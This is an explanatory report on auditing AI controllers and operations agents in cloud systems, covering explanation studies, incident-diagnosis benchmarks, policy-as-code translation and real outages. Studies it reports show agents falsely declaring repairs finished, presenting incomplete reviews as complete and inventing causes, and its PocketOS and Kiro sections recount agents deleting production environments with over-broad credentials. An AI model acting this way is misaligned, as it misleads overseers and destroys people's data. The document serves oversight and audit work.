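The baseline was 400 too low, and the two inputs lowered the forecast by another 300, for a total error of 700. The scores account only for the 300, and they can't show that the forecaster was wrong to subtract it, since load had been falling and might have kept falling on most such afternoons. The error might have come from an unrecorded sale, out-of-date training data or bad luck.

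To find out whether the forecaster reacts too strongly to dips in load, the auditor needs to look at many decisions. If the shop has a year of records, engineers can rerun the forecaster without recent traffic as an input and compare the errors with those of the original. If the forecasts are more accurate without that input on afternoons when load has dipped, that is evidence that the forecaster overreacts.

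### What engineers could answer with XRL-DINE

The user study of XRL-DINE, the tool that shows how a controller trades off its goals, is closer to cloud operations. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave 54 people the tool's charts for 21 steps of the simulated web application. Without seeing the reward formula, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, why the controller chose one action over another, and which goals it was pursuing.

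On average, they answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for random answers. A third got all eight right. The share of correct answers to individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. The group of questions with the lowest average, 72%, asked why the controller made a particular decision and how certain it was, which are the questions an auditor would ask most often.

This is good evidence that people can learn to read the charts quickly, but weaker evidence that the charts help, because the study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argue that a comparison would have been unfair because people without the tool could realistically only have guessed. But people given an ordinary log of measurements and actions might have answered some of the questions, particularly those about the system's state. Without such a group, the study cannot show how much the charts add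 to a good decision record.

The participants were also not typical operators. Students and researchers made up 82% of them, and only 11% said they worked in industry. Only 22 of the 54 answered all the control questions about the background material correctly, and those 22 scored higher, at 82%. Another 23 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and Metzger and colleagues excluded them. If those 23 gave up because the charts confused them, the true average would be lower.

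Of participants' ratings of the tool's usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% negative. For ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative.

### Better decisions or only more confidence

Such ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four programs to play Ms. Pacman with different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people recruited online four kinds of explanation and asked them to identify each program's goal from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

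| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the description were little better than chance. The more confident they were in these answers, the less often they were right, and only 20.8% of the answers marked "very confident" were correct. They were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers based on saliency maps, although those answers were no better than guesses. Two of the methods explain only the next action, so a question about long-term goals was a hard test for them. Towers and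 colleagues also acknowledge that some participants found the survey confusing.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied a task much like an auditor's. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts from a program that detects attacks on drones. The program was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the program's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations. Participants answered before and after using these aids.

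| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct answer when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but the groups that received them did only slightly better than the 70% (14 of 20 alerts) a person would have scored by accepting every verdict without looking. Much of their improvement could have come from agreeing more often with the program, which was usually right. People with explanations were also much more likely to abandon a correct answer for the program's wrong one. This happened most often with the chatbot, which participants rated as slightly more useful than the dashboard.

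This is a serious problem for auditors because audits tend to concern cases where the controller may have been wrong. Auditors can guard against it by writing down their own view of a decision before they read the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest designs that make people stop and check the evidence before they accept an answer.

Expertise may only partly protect people from wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, people made more mistakes than a control group with no AI, whether the suggestion was a label alone or came with written reasons or highlighted text. With labels alone, tutors answered 66.0% of these questions wrongly and the public 75.5%. When the only explanation was written reasons, tutors and the public no longer differed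 significantly.

### Debugging and tests by intervention

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept most of this evidence and still use the explanations to find faults. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still suggest what an engineer should check next when debugging. Sinan's developers used LIME scores this way to trace delays to Redis, and a wrong score would only have wasted some of their time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as one signal among several for debugging and validating a model. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps to track how a program's attention to different objects changes during training, which lets developers compare programs without relying on any single map.

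An auditor can use explanations similarly if somebody tests a prediction drawn from each one. Suppose an explanation of the shop's forecast implies that removing the calendar would raise the forecast by 100, to 1,300. The auditor runs version 41 again without the calendar. A result of 1,300 confirms the prediction, while 1,400 shows that the explanation fits the wrong forecaster. This test distinguishes the two forecasters, which the Shapley scores could not do.

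Nguyen and colleagues checked their explanations by replacing the highest-scoring inputs with other values from the training data and measuring how far the program's confidence fell. Both of the shop's forecasters would pass a simpler version of this test, because it would confirm the ranking of the inputs but not the amounts. Removing recent traffic raises the first forecast by 200 and the second by 300, and removing the calendar raises them by 100 and 200, so recent traffic matters more in both.

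*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies a stricter test to explanations of a program that plays Crafter, a survival game. A language model reads the explanation and predicts what the program will do in an unseen situation, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Before this test, the paper's software checks explanations by editing the game state and observing what the program actually decides. The paper treats this evidence as more reliable than SHAP scores, which it describes as useful but possibly noisy.

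The altered inputs also have to be realistic. Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself instead of blurring parts of the picture, because a program may react strangely to a picture the game could never produce. If an auditor raises the shop's recorded load to test the forecaster, related measurements such as processor use should rise too. The auditor also needs a way to run the forecaster on altered inputs, which a customer who rents one has only if the provider allows it.

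## Whether the reasons an operations agent gives are supported by its evidence

Unlike a forecaster, an operations agent writes its own explanations. If an agent had dealt with the web shop's slow afternoon, its final report might have read: "Pages were slow because a sale brought in more traffic than forecast. The payment service had no errors. I raised the shop from 15 replicas to 19, and response times are back to normal."

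An auditor could doubt an agent's stated reasons on two grounds. The evidence the agent collected may not support them, which the auditor can often establish from records of what the agent did. Or the evidence may fully support them, but the language model may have acted for other reasons, which is much harder to establish.

### What the model wrote and what other software recorded

An agent's work on an incident leaves five kinds of material.

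| Material | Example from the shop | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An alert that pages are slow | A person or a monitoring system |
| Tool calls | A query for the current load | The model writes the query, and the surrounding software sends and records it |
| Returned data | 1,900 requests a second | The tool |
| Written reasoning | "Load is far above the forecast, so the shop needs more replicas" | The model |
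| Final report | The text above | The model |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the model's text with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding-agent sessions. The final reports mentioned about one in eleven of the agents' actions. Another language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even when it only had to identify broad categories of action, such as reading or writing a file. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done.

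A summary has to leave most things out, so low coverage isn't a fault in itself. Coverage was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work. But an auditor who has only the report can't reconstruct the investigation. The stored reasoning may not help much either, because only 11.5% of the sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was so short that it was probably a summary.

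Tool records are better evidence, but the agent chooses what to ask for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for mistakes and filtered the output down to one line. That line showed how many files the program had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean," although the line showed only that the program had finished, not whether it had found mistakes. An auditor therefore has to read the agent's query as well as the tool's output.

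### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* tests whether agents collect the evidence a sound diagnosis needs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built it by introducing faults into two demonstration applications on Kubernetes, an online shop with 11 services and a train booking system with 41. They kept only the faults that caused the intended failure, which left 754 faults of 57 types, from wrong passwords to bugs in the code.

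They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on each broken system and stored the outputs, on average 599 per fault for the shop and 1,708 for the booking system. Agents query these stored outputs instead of a live system, so every agent investigates the same incident but has to decide for itself what to look at. Storing so many outputs also largely avoids missing results when replaying an agent.

For each fault, Wang and colleagues also drew up a graph of the facts that a sound diagnosis needs and the tool outputs that would establish each one. Each graph has about three facts, often with more than one way to establish them. Two experienced engineers reviewed every graph, and a third settled disagreements.

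One type of fault is a selector mismatch. A Kubernetes service has a selector, such as `app=shop`, and sends requests only to replicas with that label. If the selector and the label differ, the service has nowhere to send requests. The evidence for this diagnosis is

no replicas available to the service AND (a file showing both selector and label OR (the selector AND the replicas' labels)).

To score an incomplete investigation, each AND takes the average of its parts and each OR takes the best one.

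In one case, an agent found that the shipping service had no available replicas and that its selector was `app=shipping_service`. It correctly reported a selector mismatch but never looked at the replicas' labels, which were `app=shippingservice`, without the underscore. The agent's evidence was incomplete because it had the symptom but only half of the comparison, so it scored (1 + ½) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

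The underscore was a good hint, but a service also has no available replicas if somebody has set their number to zero, which is another of the 57 faults. An engineer would still have had to look up the label to repair the selector. In another case, an agent saw response times jump from 2 to 4,004 milliseconds and blamed a delay in the code of a product catalogue. It was right, because the code contained a three-second pause, but it had never opened the code, and network trouble can produce a similar jump.

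Wang and colleagues tested eleven models. On average, the models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases on the shop and 49% on the booking system. GPT-5 did so in 68% of cases on both, but it had incomplete evidence for nearly half of its correct diagnoses (33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the booking system). In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected all the evidence it needed but still named the wrong fault.

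To check whether the graphs were too strict, Wang and colleagues read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault, so the agent had partly guessed. In the other five, the agent had found a valid route that the graph lacked.

The agents chose their answers from lists of components and faults, which makes guessing easier than in a real incident. They also submitted a diagnosis without reasons, so these results show how well they investigated but not how honestly they would have described their investigation. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be more thorough.

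The software around the model also affects how much evidence it collects. When Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, it collected complete evidence in 68% of cases on the shop and 38% on the booking system. With the coding tool Codex in place of the loop, the figures were 83% and 81%. Accuracy rose less, from 81% to 86% on the shop and from 55% to 67% on the booking system, so a company that judged the two set-ups only by their answers would miss most of the difference. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which analysed 5,000 investigations by agents on another set of faults, likewise found that an agent can locate a fault correctly and still leave gaps in its account of cause and effect.

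### Settling on the first plausible fault

Agents can also find a real fault that did not cause the incident. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 90 problems on live systems to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in May 2026. In some runs, the researchers added short, harmless disturbances like those in any large system. Every agent's rate of correct diagnoses was lower in those runs, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

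Clark and colleagues read the traces and found that the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of a shop was missing a required setting. One agent blamed another component's low memory limit, a second blamed the monitoring software, and neither looked at the front end in any run.

An auditor who only compared such a diagnosis with the tool records might accept it, because the memory limit was low. But nothing in the records connects the limit to the failure, and they contain no query about the component that failed. The auditor therefore also has to look for what the agent did not examine.

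Sometimes the trace contains evidence against the diagnosis. In another problem, a program crashed because someone had changed its database password, but agents often blamed a lack of memory. They had seen a basic network check succeed while the program's own connection failed, which suggests a login problem. One agent mentioned the password command several times before concluding that memory was the cause.

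An agent may also report a cause that doesn't exist. After seeing a gap of about 300 milliseconds in timing data, one agent reported that a network rule was delaying traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, so no tool output could have shown it. The real fault involved a memory-management setting the agent had never inspected.

A successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct. Agents in SREGym repaired 68–89% of the problems they had diagnosed correctly, but also 22–62% of those they had diagnosed wrongly. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and others kept trying fixes until one worked. In Microsoft's example, memory use fell after the restart, which shows that the restart freed memory but not why memory had filled up.

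### Reports of finished repairs

*Incident-Arena* (September 2026), by Fu, Drabla and colleagues, covers some of the newest models with published results on repairs. Ten models made a total of 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks on live applications. Software then checked whether the application worked under continuing traffic and whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 44%.

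Agents often declared success too early. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts. They declared the job complete in 549 of these, although only 15 of the 595 passed.

Fu and colleagues also tested what agents report when a repair can't last. In one task, a hidden process brought back a database fault about once a second. The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 attempts. Before each false report, it had successfully written a test entry to the database in the moment before the fault returned. The agent had real evidence, but only that the database had worked once. In the ordinary version of the task, all 17 repairs worked and all 17 reports were correct. This was a small test of one agent in an unusual set-up, but an auditor could meet the same problem with any fault that comes and goes.

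An agent's reports can also increase much faster than its investigation. *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026), by Tian, Bai and colleagues, puts an agent in charge of an application while about 60 overlapping faults arrive within an hour, and gives it a turn every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. As faults piled up, one simple agent went from about 4 reports per turn to 36, while its queries rose only from 9 to 14, so it went from more than two queries per report to about 0.4.

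Tian and colleagues chose two cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and most faults lasted only a few minutes, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. In shorter runs with only five faults, the same simple agent repaired half of them. The scoring method is still useful to an auditor because it relies on recorded system evidence and gives no credit for an agent's claim to have repaired something.

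Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared final reports with tool records. In 1,140 runs, twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, reviewed sets of files. One set described a company's cloud infrastructure. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of reviews, even though a single line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

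Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% were presented as complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Reviews falsely presented as complete missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as reviews that covered every file. An operations agent's claim to have checked every service needs the same kind of test, although handling an incident differs from reviewing files.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An auditor with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

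### Whether the written reasons drove the decision

Even if the tool records support every reason the agent gave, the model may have acted because of something it never mentioned, such as a colleague's note in the incident file suggesting more replicas. Smyth and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from overclaiming, because a tool record can show that an agent never opened a file but cannot show what influenced the model.

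Research from 2023 to 2026 suggests that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that several groups put a hint in a prompt and found that models frequently followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models may also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a long argument doesn't show that the model used it to decide. Written reasoning tends to reflect the real process better when the model needs it to reach the answer. If that holds for operations agents, their reasoning may be more informative for a difficult diagnosis with many steps than for a routine restart.

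One test is to change the factor the agent called decisive and see whether its decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes a version of this for language models in general. For the shop, the auditor would replay the incident with the stored tool results, changing the load from 1,900 requests a second to 1,200 and adjusting processor use and response times to match. If the agent still requested 19 replicas, load was probably not its real reason. The auditor would need the same version of the model and several runs. The result would show how the model usually behaves, but couldn't prove what happened that afternoon.

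### Checking the agent's claims one by one

Defenders of written reasons can reply that an auditor doesn't have to take the reasons on trust. A stated reason is a claim the auditor can check, and it shows where to start looking, which a forecaster's weights don't. If the evidence available at the time supports the reason, the action was defensible on those grounds, whatever happened inside the model.

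This reply is convincing if somebody does the checking. The auditor first splits the agent's report into individual claims and finds the tool calls behind each one. The result for the shop might look like this, with some details invented.

| Claim | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic was higher than forecast | A stored forecast of 1,200 and a query that returned 1,900 | Supported |
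| A sale caused it | No query about sales | Unsupported, though it may be true |
| The payment service had no errors | A search of the past five minutes, when pages had been slow for 20 | Supported for those five minutes only |
| The agent raised the shop to 19 replicas | A command from the agent's account in the Kubernetes audit log, and 19 replicas running three minutes later | Supported |
| Response times are back to normal | One test page that loaded quickly ten seconds after the command, with 15 replicas still running | Unsupported |

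If the agent queried the load only after adding the replicas, the figure of 1,900 may show that the action was sensible, but it can't have been the reason for it. If the data still exist, the auditor can run the missing queries about the sale and the response times. The auditor should then look for other causes that fit the same evidence, and for any result in the trace that contradicts the diagnosis.

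A company could prepare for part of this work by listing the facts needed to diagnose each of its common faults, as Wang and colleagues did. Software could then check an agent's tool calls against the list before the agent changes anything.

If another language model does the rest of the checking, it may accept claims that the evidence does not support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a person and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the same 99 claims, which simple text matching had failed to settle. The person found support in the log for 36 and the model for 66, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A stronger model might do better, but the company would first have to compare its verdicts with people's.

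Claims are easier to check if the agent writes them to be checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that a claim of success state what the agent checked, under what conditions, which record supports the claim, and what remains unverified. The shop's agent could have written that one test page loaded quickly while 15 replicas were running, and that it had not measured response times since the new replicas started. An auditor could confirm that from two log entries, and the engineer on duty would have known to measure again.

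## Whether obeying written policy prevents harmful decisions

The replica removal that caused the shop's afternoon overload complied with every rule in the written policy. The controller requested a cut from 20 replicas to 12, and the removal limit raised that to 15, which is above the minimum of 10. Load then reached 1,900 requests a second, or about 127 for each replica, 27% more than the 100 the engineers had planned on. If the controller had removed nothing, each of the 20 replicas would have had 95.

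The policy still helped, because with 12 replicas, each would have received about 158 requests a second, 58% above plan. But the removal limit controls only how fast the shop loses replicas, not whether it should lose any.

An auditor can confirm from the policy-check log that the removal complied with both rules. Neither rule used the forecast of 1,200, so the log entry would be the same whether the forecast was sound or baseless.

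Even in hindsight, it is hard to say which rule the policy was missing. A rule requiring enough replicas for the current load would have allowed the same removal, because the load of 1,480 needed only 15 replicas. A rule based on the load half an hour earlier, 1,720, would have kept 18, one fewer than the shop turned out to need. A rule based on the top of the forecast's range, 1,950, would have kept all 20, but on most afternoons the shop would have paid for replicas it didn't use.

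### Five gaps in a written policy

A controller can obey a policy and still do harm for at least five reasons.

| Gap | How it could arise in the shop | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | Nothing requires spare replicas when the forecast is uncertain | The full list of rules, read against what happened |
| The code differs from the written rule | The code limits each command to 25% and ignores earlier removals | Test cases run on the code |
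| Permissions are too broad | The autoscaler's account can also delete the shop's database | The account's permissions, compared with the commands it needs |
| Permitted actions combine badly | The autoscaler removes five replicas just as another controller sends the shop extra traffic | Both controllers' logs, on one timeline |
| The check uses stale facts | The count of recent removals arrives a minute late, so the check allows three more straight after the first five | The age of each fact in the log |

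The shop's overload involved only a missing rule, but real incidents often involve several gaps at once, as three well-documented ones from 2025 and 2026 show.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The best of the three accounts describes ordinary automation with no learned model. DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many of the company's other services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect.

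Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly, and its check was out of date by the time it acted. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence of events is the one AWS reported.

| Step | Plan in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| The slow Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, and it is | 99 |
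| A fast Enactor applies plan 140 | 140 |
| The slow Enactor applies plan 100 without checking again | 100 |
| The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plans much older than 140, including plan 100 | None |

DynamoDB's domain name in the Northern Virginia region no longer led to any addresses. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Programs could not make new connections to the database from 11:48 p.m. until about 2:40 a.m.

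Both Enactors had followed their rules, but the check relied on outdated information, and two permitted actions, applying a plan and deleting old ones, together produced the empty record. Either a rule against deleting the plan in force or a second check at the moment of writing would have prevented this.

The trouble then spread to the service that rents out servers. Its management software needs DynamoDB to keep renewing a lease on each physical machine, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines.

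Later that morning, new servers went into use before their network settings had arrived. They failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them, so the software that distributes traffic took them out of service. Avoiding servers that fail a health check is a sensible rule, but here it reduced capacity. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36. The whole event lasted more than 14 hours.

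AWS's account gives the order of events, often to the minute, and names the faulty check, but it does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. People wrote all this automation and could read it, yet nobody noticed the fault until an unusual delay exposed it, so requiring readable controllers would not have been enough to prevent this outage.

### Cost Explorer and the Kiro agent

Much less is public about a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes. According to The Standard's account of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention and that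 such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*).

In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The Decoder reports that the company also said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
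| What caused the interruption? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
| Why was the action possible? | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| How serious was it? | It lasted 13 hours | It was brief, affected one service in one region, and led to no customer inquiries |
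| Was there another? | At least two production outages | No second event affected AWS |

The two accounts can both be true, because the newspaper's sources describe what chose the action and Amazon describes what permitted it. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. The disagreement over a second outage may partly depend on what counts as an outage, because Amazon also told reporters that a second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

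Amazon attributed the incident to overly broad permissions. Its explanation also suggests that a rule was missing, since Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems only afterwards. But broad permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. If engineers with the same permissions would almost never have deleted the environment, the choice to use an agent also mattered. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that would require comparing how often people and agents with similar permissions make damaging changes.

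An auditor inside the company could probably establish the main facts from records of the role's permissions that day, the commands Kiro sent, and any approval an engineer gave. Outsiders have only the newspaper's unnamed sources and Amazon's statements.

A dispute over later incidents shows why the original records matter. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. A tamper-evident log would have kept both versions of the document, but it could not have shown whether the deletion removed an admission or corrected a mistake.

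### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. When a login didn't work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

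The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's software deleted the database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, and the newest one it could restore was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, rental companies had no record of their bookings.

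*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the main points. The request carried a valid token, so Railway treated it like any other. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

The two accounts differ on how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make the right choice obvious. A writer for The Daily WTF created a project token and found no option to restrict it further. These statements are partly compatible, because a project token limits where its holder can act, but Abdelwahab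 doesn't describe a token that would allow changes to domains and forbid deletions. A token limited to the test environment might have prevented the accident, though one for the production environment might not have.

Crane at first believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

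The most quoted evidence is the agent's "confession", which it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. It said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission on the record. The text is good evidence that the model could list its instructions, but weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model wrote it afterwards and in answer to an accusing question.

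One of the instructions the agent quoted was to "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks. Git tracks changes to code, and the agent had sent its command to Railway instead, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, although any engineer would have understood its purpose. The rule was also only text in the model's prompt, and nothing enforced it. The only check that could have refused the command was on the token's permissions, which were far too broad.

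### Errors in turning sentences into code

The published accounts do not attribute any of the three incidents to a rule that was wrongly translated into code. Tests of such translations suggest that this is partly luck, at least when a language model does the translating.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of how easily it goes wrong. A company lets its finance managers make payments in business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, but this second condition doesn't apply to requests from the company's own network. The intended rule is

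business hours AND (approved invoice OR company network).

A natural way to write it is as one rule for approved invoices and a separate one for the network exception, which gives

(business hours AND approved invoice) OR company network.

A manager at the office could then issue a payment at midnight. The second version is valid code, and a reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues asked language models to write rules in Cedar, Amazon's permission language, for 375 invented scenarios. A solver ran checks on each result, some for requests the rules must allow and others for requests they must deny. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code in 97.9% of cases, but its rules passed every check in only 33.6%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. Testing only whether the code was valid would therefore have missed almost all of the errors.

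This test was strict because failing one of several checks counts as a failure. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. Software also generated the checks, which may reflect one reading of an ambiguous sentence. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), from a related group, reports a higher figure for a different model and test. GPT-6 Luna wrote rules equivalent to the correct ones in 66% of 200 cases.

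The same model reached 89% when Vatsa and colleagues put it inside a longer process. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, first approves a small condition for each sentence. Software combines these conditions into a target, and the model then writes rules to match it. If the rules allow too much or too little, the solver finds a request that shows the error, and the model tries again.

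The solver can't detect a mistake that the reviewer has approved. In one example, a musician lets "band members" download her new album. If the reviewer accepts "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it, and every later check will pass because the rules match that reading.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested the translation of written access control policies into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, a Claude model produced code that passed all the tests for only 15.3% of 372 sentences. Most of the failures were harmless because the model returned no code. It wrote code for 77 sentences, and the code passed for 74% of them.

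The errors in the remaining code matter more because many of them gave too much access. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" can become a rule for every nurse. For three of five sentences about people's own records, the code left out the condition that the record must be theirs. For five of eight sentences that prohibited something, the code contained no working prohibition. These samples are tiny, but auditors can look for such omissions.

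Results are better when the model only fills in a form for each sentence and ordinary software writes the code. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, report that 95.7% of 714 sentences were translated faithfully, although only 77.0% had no fault of any kind. They also translated each rule back into English and asked a model whether the original sentence stated it. This check sent about a tenth of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. By contrast, tests of whether the rules were well formed caught only 11 of 120 deliberately inserted errors.

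Even a faithful translation of written policy can lose conditions that the enforcing software can't express. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into a standard access-control program, which gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But the program can't evaluate conditions such as "until registration closes", so 98 of 715 permissions applied whether or not their conditions were met. They recommend the safer option of leaving those permissions out and having another program check the conditions.

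*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which developers should be able to read a project's files, but a model might write a rule that covers everything whose name begins with "project-" instead of only what is under "project-data/". The paper adds that subtle faults like this are not specific to rules written by models.

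All these tests concern who may access what. Operational limits may be harder to translate. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that Cedar keeps no record of earlier actions, so by itself it can't enforce a rule about their order. The shop's limit on removals in any ten minutes poses the same problem because it also depends on earlier actions.

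### Adding the missing rule

Supporters of policy checks can reply that each incident revealed a missing or faulty rule, which the company then fixed. Amazon required peer review, and Railway delayed deletions. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, similar to the shop's limit on removing replicas. Engineers have no comparable line to correct in a model's weights.

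People can also write a good rule without foreseeing the cause of a failure. Railway's delay would have protected PocketOS equally well from a tired engineer, a thief with a stolen token or a bug. The shop's removal limit reduced the overload although the people who wrote it knew nothing about the forecast. Rules that limit the size of an action, or keep it reversible, are probably the best protection against cases nobody has thought of.

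General rules do not cover everything, because people write them with certain failures in mind. Amazon's support website depends on another system for information about customers' accounts. AWS had designed the website to carry on without that system if its responses failed. During the DynamoDB outage, the system instead returned invalid data, which AWS had not planned for, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

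Rules can also conflict with each other. A limit on removing capacity that keeps healthy servers in use when health checks are wrong also keeps broken servers in use when the checks are right. And if a policy only restricts what a controller may do, a controller can comply by doing nothing. For example, the shop's rules would have allowed its controller to stay at 15 replicas all evening.

A long list of rules also has drawbacks. Mondl and colleagues worked with an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues used language models to cover more. They then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks in which the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. The larger set of rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change something. They present this as evidence of better coverage,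 but they didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job. They also report from field tests that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when rules are too strict.

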